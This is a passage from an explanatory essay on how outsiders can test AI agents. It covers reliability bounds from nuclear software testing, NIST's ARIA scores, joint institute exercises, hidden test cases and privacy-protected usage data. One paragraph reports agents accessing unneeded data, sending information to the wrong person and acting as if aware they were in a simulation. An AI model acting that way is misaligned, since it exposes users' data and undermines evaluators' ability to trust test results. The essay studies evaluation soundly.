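The calculation needs a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for every combination of traits, which is hard to get from a few hundred conversations. It also covers only users who resemble someone in the test.

### Limits for a nuclear shutdown system

Engineers who test nuclear protection software face a stricter version of this problem, because they have to set an upper limit on the failure rate even when no test has failed. For the computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station, testers simulated 5,000 emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand. This claim assumes that the simulated emergencies were mixed in the same proportions as real ones. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) described this dependence on a particular pattern of use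 as one of the main problems with reliability testing.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what happens when the proportions are wrong. If pᵢ is the real share of emergencies of type i, and the system has passed all nᵢ tests of that type, then with 95% confidence:

Failure probability ≤ 3.0 × the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ

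In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests of five types of emergency. If the proportions are right, the limit is 0.1%. But only six of the tests were of the rarest type. Six passes are weak evidence, since a system that fails 39% of the time would still pass all six about once in 20 attempts. If the real share of that type is 10.2% instead of 0.2%, the limit rises to 4.0%, about 40 times the original. (The formula gives 5.1%, because it simplifies in the cautious direction.)

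Adding well-chosen tests solves most of this problem. With 300 extra tests of the rarest type, the worst limit falls to about 0.23%, even if any of the five types could be ten percentage points more common than expected. With 300 extra tests of every type, which is 50% more testing in total, it returns to 0.1%.

A shop could use this to plan its tests by setting a minimum number of conversations for each rare situation. The limit itself is less useful for a refund agent, because it applies only when no test fails. Conversations also don't fall into types as neatly as reactor emergencies do, and a type with no tests has no useful limit.

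Conservative Bayesian inference deals with a different assumption, the assessor's belief about the system's reliability before testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the assessor considers every prior belief that fits the available evidence, updates each one with the test results and reports the most pessimistic result. An optimistic vendor and a sceptical customer can therefore agree on a result despite their different prior beliefs, but they still need tests that resemble real use.

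### An outside body writes the test

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tried setting the environment model itself. In the autumn 2024 pilot of its program for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), five organizations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST wrote three scenarios and tested applications with fixed prompts, red teamers who tried to break the rules, and field testers who used them as ordinary people might. Any adult living in the United States could sign up for the red teaming, and 457 did, according to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*.

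NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. But the columns can be compared for a single application. With fixed prompts, the meal planner looks more than twice as risky as it does with field testers, while the TV guide looks safer. ARIA's overall score is the highest of the three, so a developer can't improve it by doing well only on the easiest kind of test.

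*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for the meal planner's result. Field testers may have missed problems that expert annotators noticed, the AI model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not reflect how people plan meals. The first can't account for most of the gap, because the expert annotators also saw fewer problems in the field testers' conversations. On the five questions that annotators answered for both kinds of test, the meal planner averaged 6.3 with fixed prompts and 2.8 with field testers.

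The third explanation is easy to believe because seven of the eight prompts asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4th, including one that specified "the more raw, the better", while field testers planned meals around their own diets and preferences. An outside body can evidently be wrong about users too, and NIST noticed the discrepancy only because it had also recruited people. The samples were small, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers across the three applications, so the exact scores matter less than the reversal.

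NIST published its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) in May, months before the tests. Publishing a plan early makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the results. However, the pilot's team decided only after testing which of the annotators' and testers' answers would count toward the score. NIST says it can make this decision at the design stage in future. It should, because the choice of questions could change a score as much as the choice of users.

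In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. A developer that follows it will probably run a better test, but will still choose its own users.

### Several bodies, several simulated users

Government institutes have also divided the work among themselves. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and tools about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. France and Korea varied the AI models, their randomness and the grading instructions, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An exercise like this can include scams and languages that a developer in San Francisco might not think of.

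Writing tasks is only part of setting an environment model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish contributing content, such as tasks or languages, from setting the framework, which includes what counts as harm and how to score it. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the AI models, and there is no record of Kenya running any. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding and access to AI models it needed were at best partly independent.

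The institutes of Singapore and Korea each built their own environment for the same test, to find out whether design choices affected the findings. Baek and colleagues gave three agents 12 routine tasks, including refunds, in both environments. In Singapore's, the agent and the simulated user took turns, while in Korea's the agent contacted the user through a tool, so the user presumably wrote only when the agent asked for something.

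No agent handled all the tasks correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task while reading data they didn't need or sending information to the wrong person, although nobody had attacked them. The reviewers also found simulated users that switched roles with the agent, and agents that behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. A second environment helps separate faults of the agent from faults of the test. But the two institutes designed the scenarios together, so a situation that neither thought of would be missing from both environments.

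Testing with several simulated users takes less work than building several environments. The tester repeats the test with each one and publishes the full range of scores, such as the 64.4% to 79.6% in *UserProxyBench*, instead of a single score. No simulated user is the obvious one to use alone, because none of the six that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching real users as a group and representing individuals.

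The range can still exclude the true result if the simulated users share a fault. In the study with 451 participants, most of the general-purpose AI models made the agent look better than people did, so averaging their results wouldn't have removed the error. Each additional simulated user also requires another full run of the test.

### Hidden cases and published rules

A developer can't train on test cases it has never seen. In July, NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation, a program that keeps test cases secret. Outside organizations supply a private dataset and a task based on it, and NIST tests developers' AI models in a closed environment. People who know the field therefore set the task, and a neutral party runs the test. The program is still small, with three tests and results from one AI model at launch, and developers can decline to take part.

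The main objection to hidden tests is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Princeton's HAL team could find the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench because the tasks were public. If they had been secret, a developer whose agent gave the right answer and failed could not have shown that the answer key was wrong. The organization running a hidden test can reduce this problem by letting an independent referee see disputed cases and by publishing old cases once it replaces them. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the cases beforehand, so that anyone can later confirm that they haven't changed. These measures require staff and a steady supply of new cases.

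Publishing the test in advance has the opposite weakness, because developers can train on it. The tester can combine the two remedies by publishing the rules and hiding the cases. The rules would include the share of each kind of user, how often tools fail, and what counts as a failure. Developers could object to an unrealistic share before the test, but wouldn't know the order numbers or the exact wording.

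A developer could still tune its agent to the published shares, which mostly helps customers if the shares match real use. But if the shares leave out a group, the agent may get worse for that group without any change in its score. The tester should therefore revise the shares regularly and keep a few situations out of the published list.

Live users make test cases hard to predict, even when the rules are public. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that field tests are less vulnerable to leaked data than benchmarks, because the inputs of thousands of testers are hard to anticipate. But field tests cost more than running a stored list of prompts, and no two runs are identical.

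### Usage data for outsiders

Outsiders guess wrong about users partly because they have no records of real use, and developers have good reasons not to hand over private conversations. But an outsider may need only a few summary figures. Suppose a company discloses that 12% of its customers leave something out. Anyone who knows how often A and B fail with each group of customers can then calculate, without reading any messages, that A would fail about 3.3% of the time overall and B about 4.5%. The outsider measures the failure rates and the company supplies the proportion of customers in each group, so neither determines the result alone.

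Even totals can reveal something about individuals if the groups are small. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each total, enough to make it hard to tell whether any one person is in the data. If one person can change a count by at most 1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of:

√2 / ε

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the noise is typically about 3, so the method works well for common situations and badly for rare ones. Noise of that size makes no practical difference to a count of 120,000 customers, but a count of three people who pasted in a forged note might come out as zero or six. Each additional total also uses up some of the protection, so a company can't answer unlimited questions.

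When totals can't describe a failure, outsiders could have their own tests run on the developer's data. Williams and colleagues published only overall rates from their graders, not the conversations. A developer could run an outsider's graders and publish only the overall rates too, or let approved researchers work with the records on its own computers. Outsiders could then look for failures the developer hadn't thought to count. The developer would have to pay for the computing and supervision, and would risk bad publicity. Outsiders without such access can use public chats like WildChat, but with larger errors.

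The developer would still control which conversations went into the records. OpenAI's study left out several groups of users, and the news publishers dispute the sample that OpenAI relies on in court. An outsider who receives a ready-made sample still has to trust the developer's choice of users. It would be better if the outsider wrote the sampling rule and the developer reported how many conversations were unavailable for sampling.
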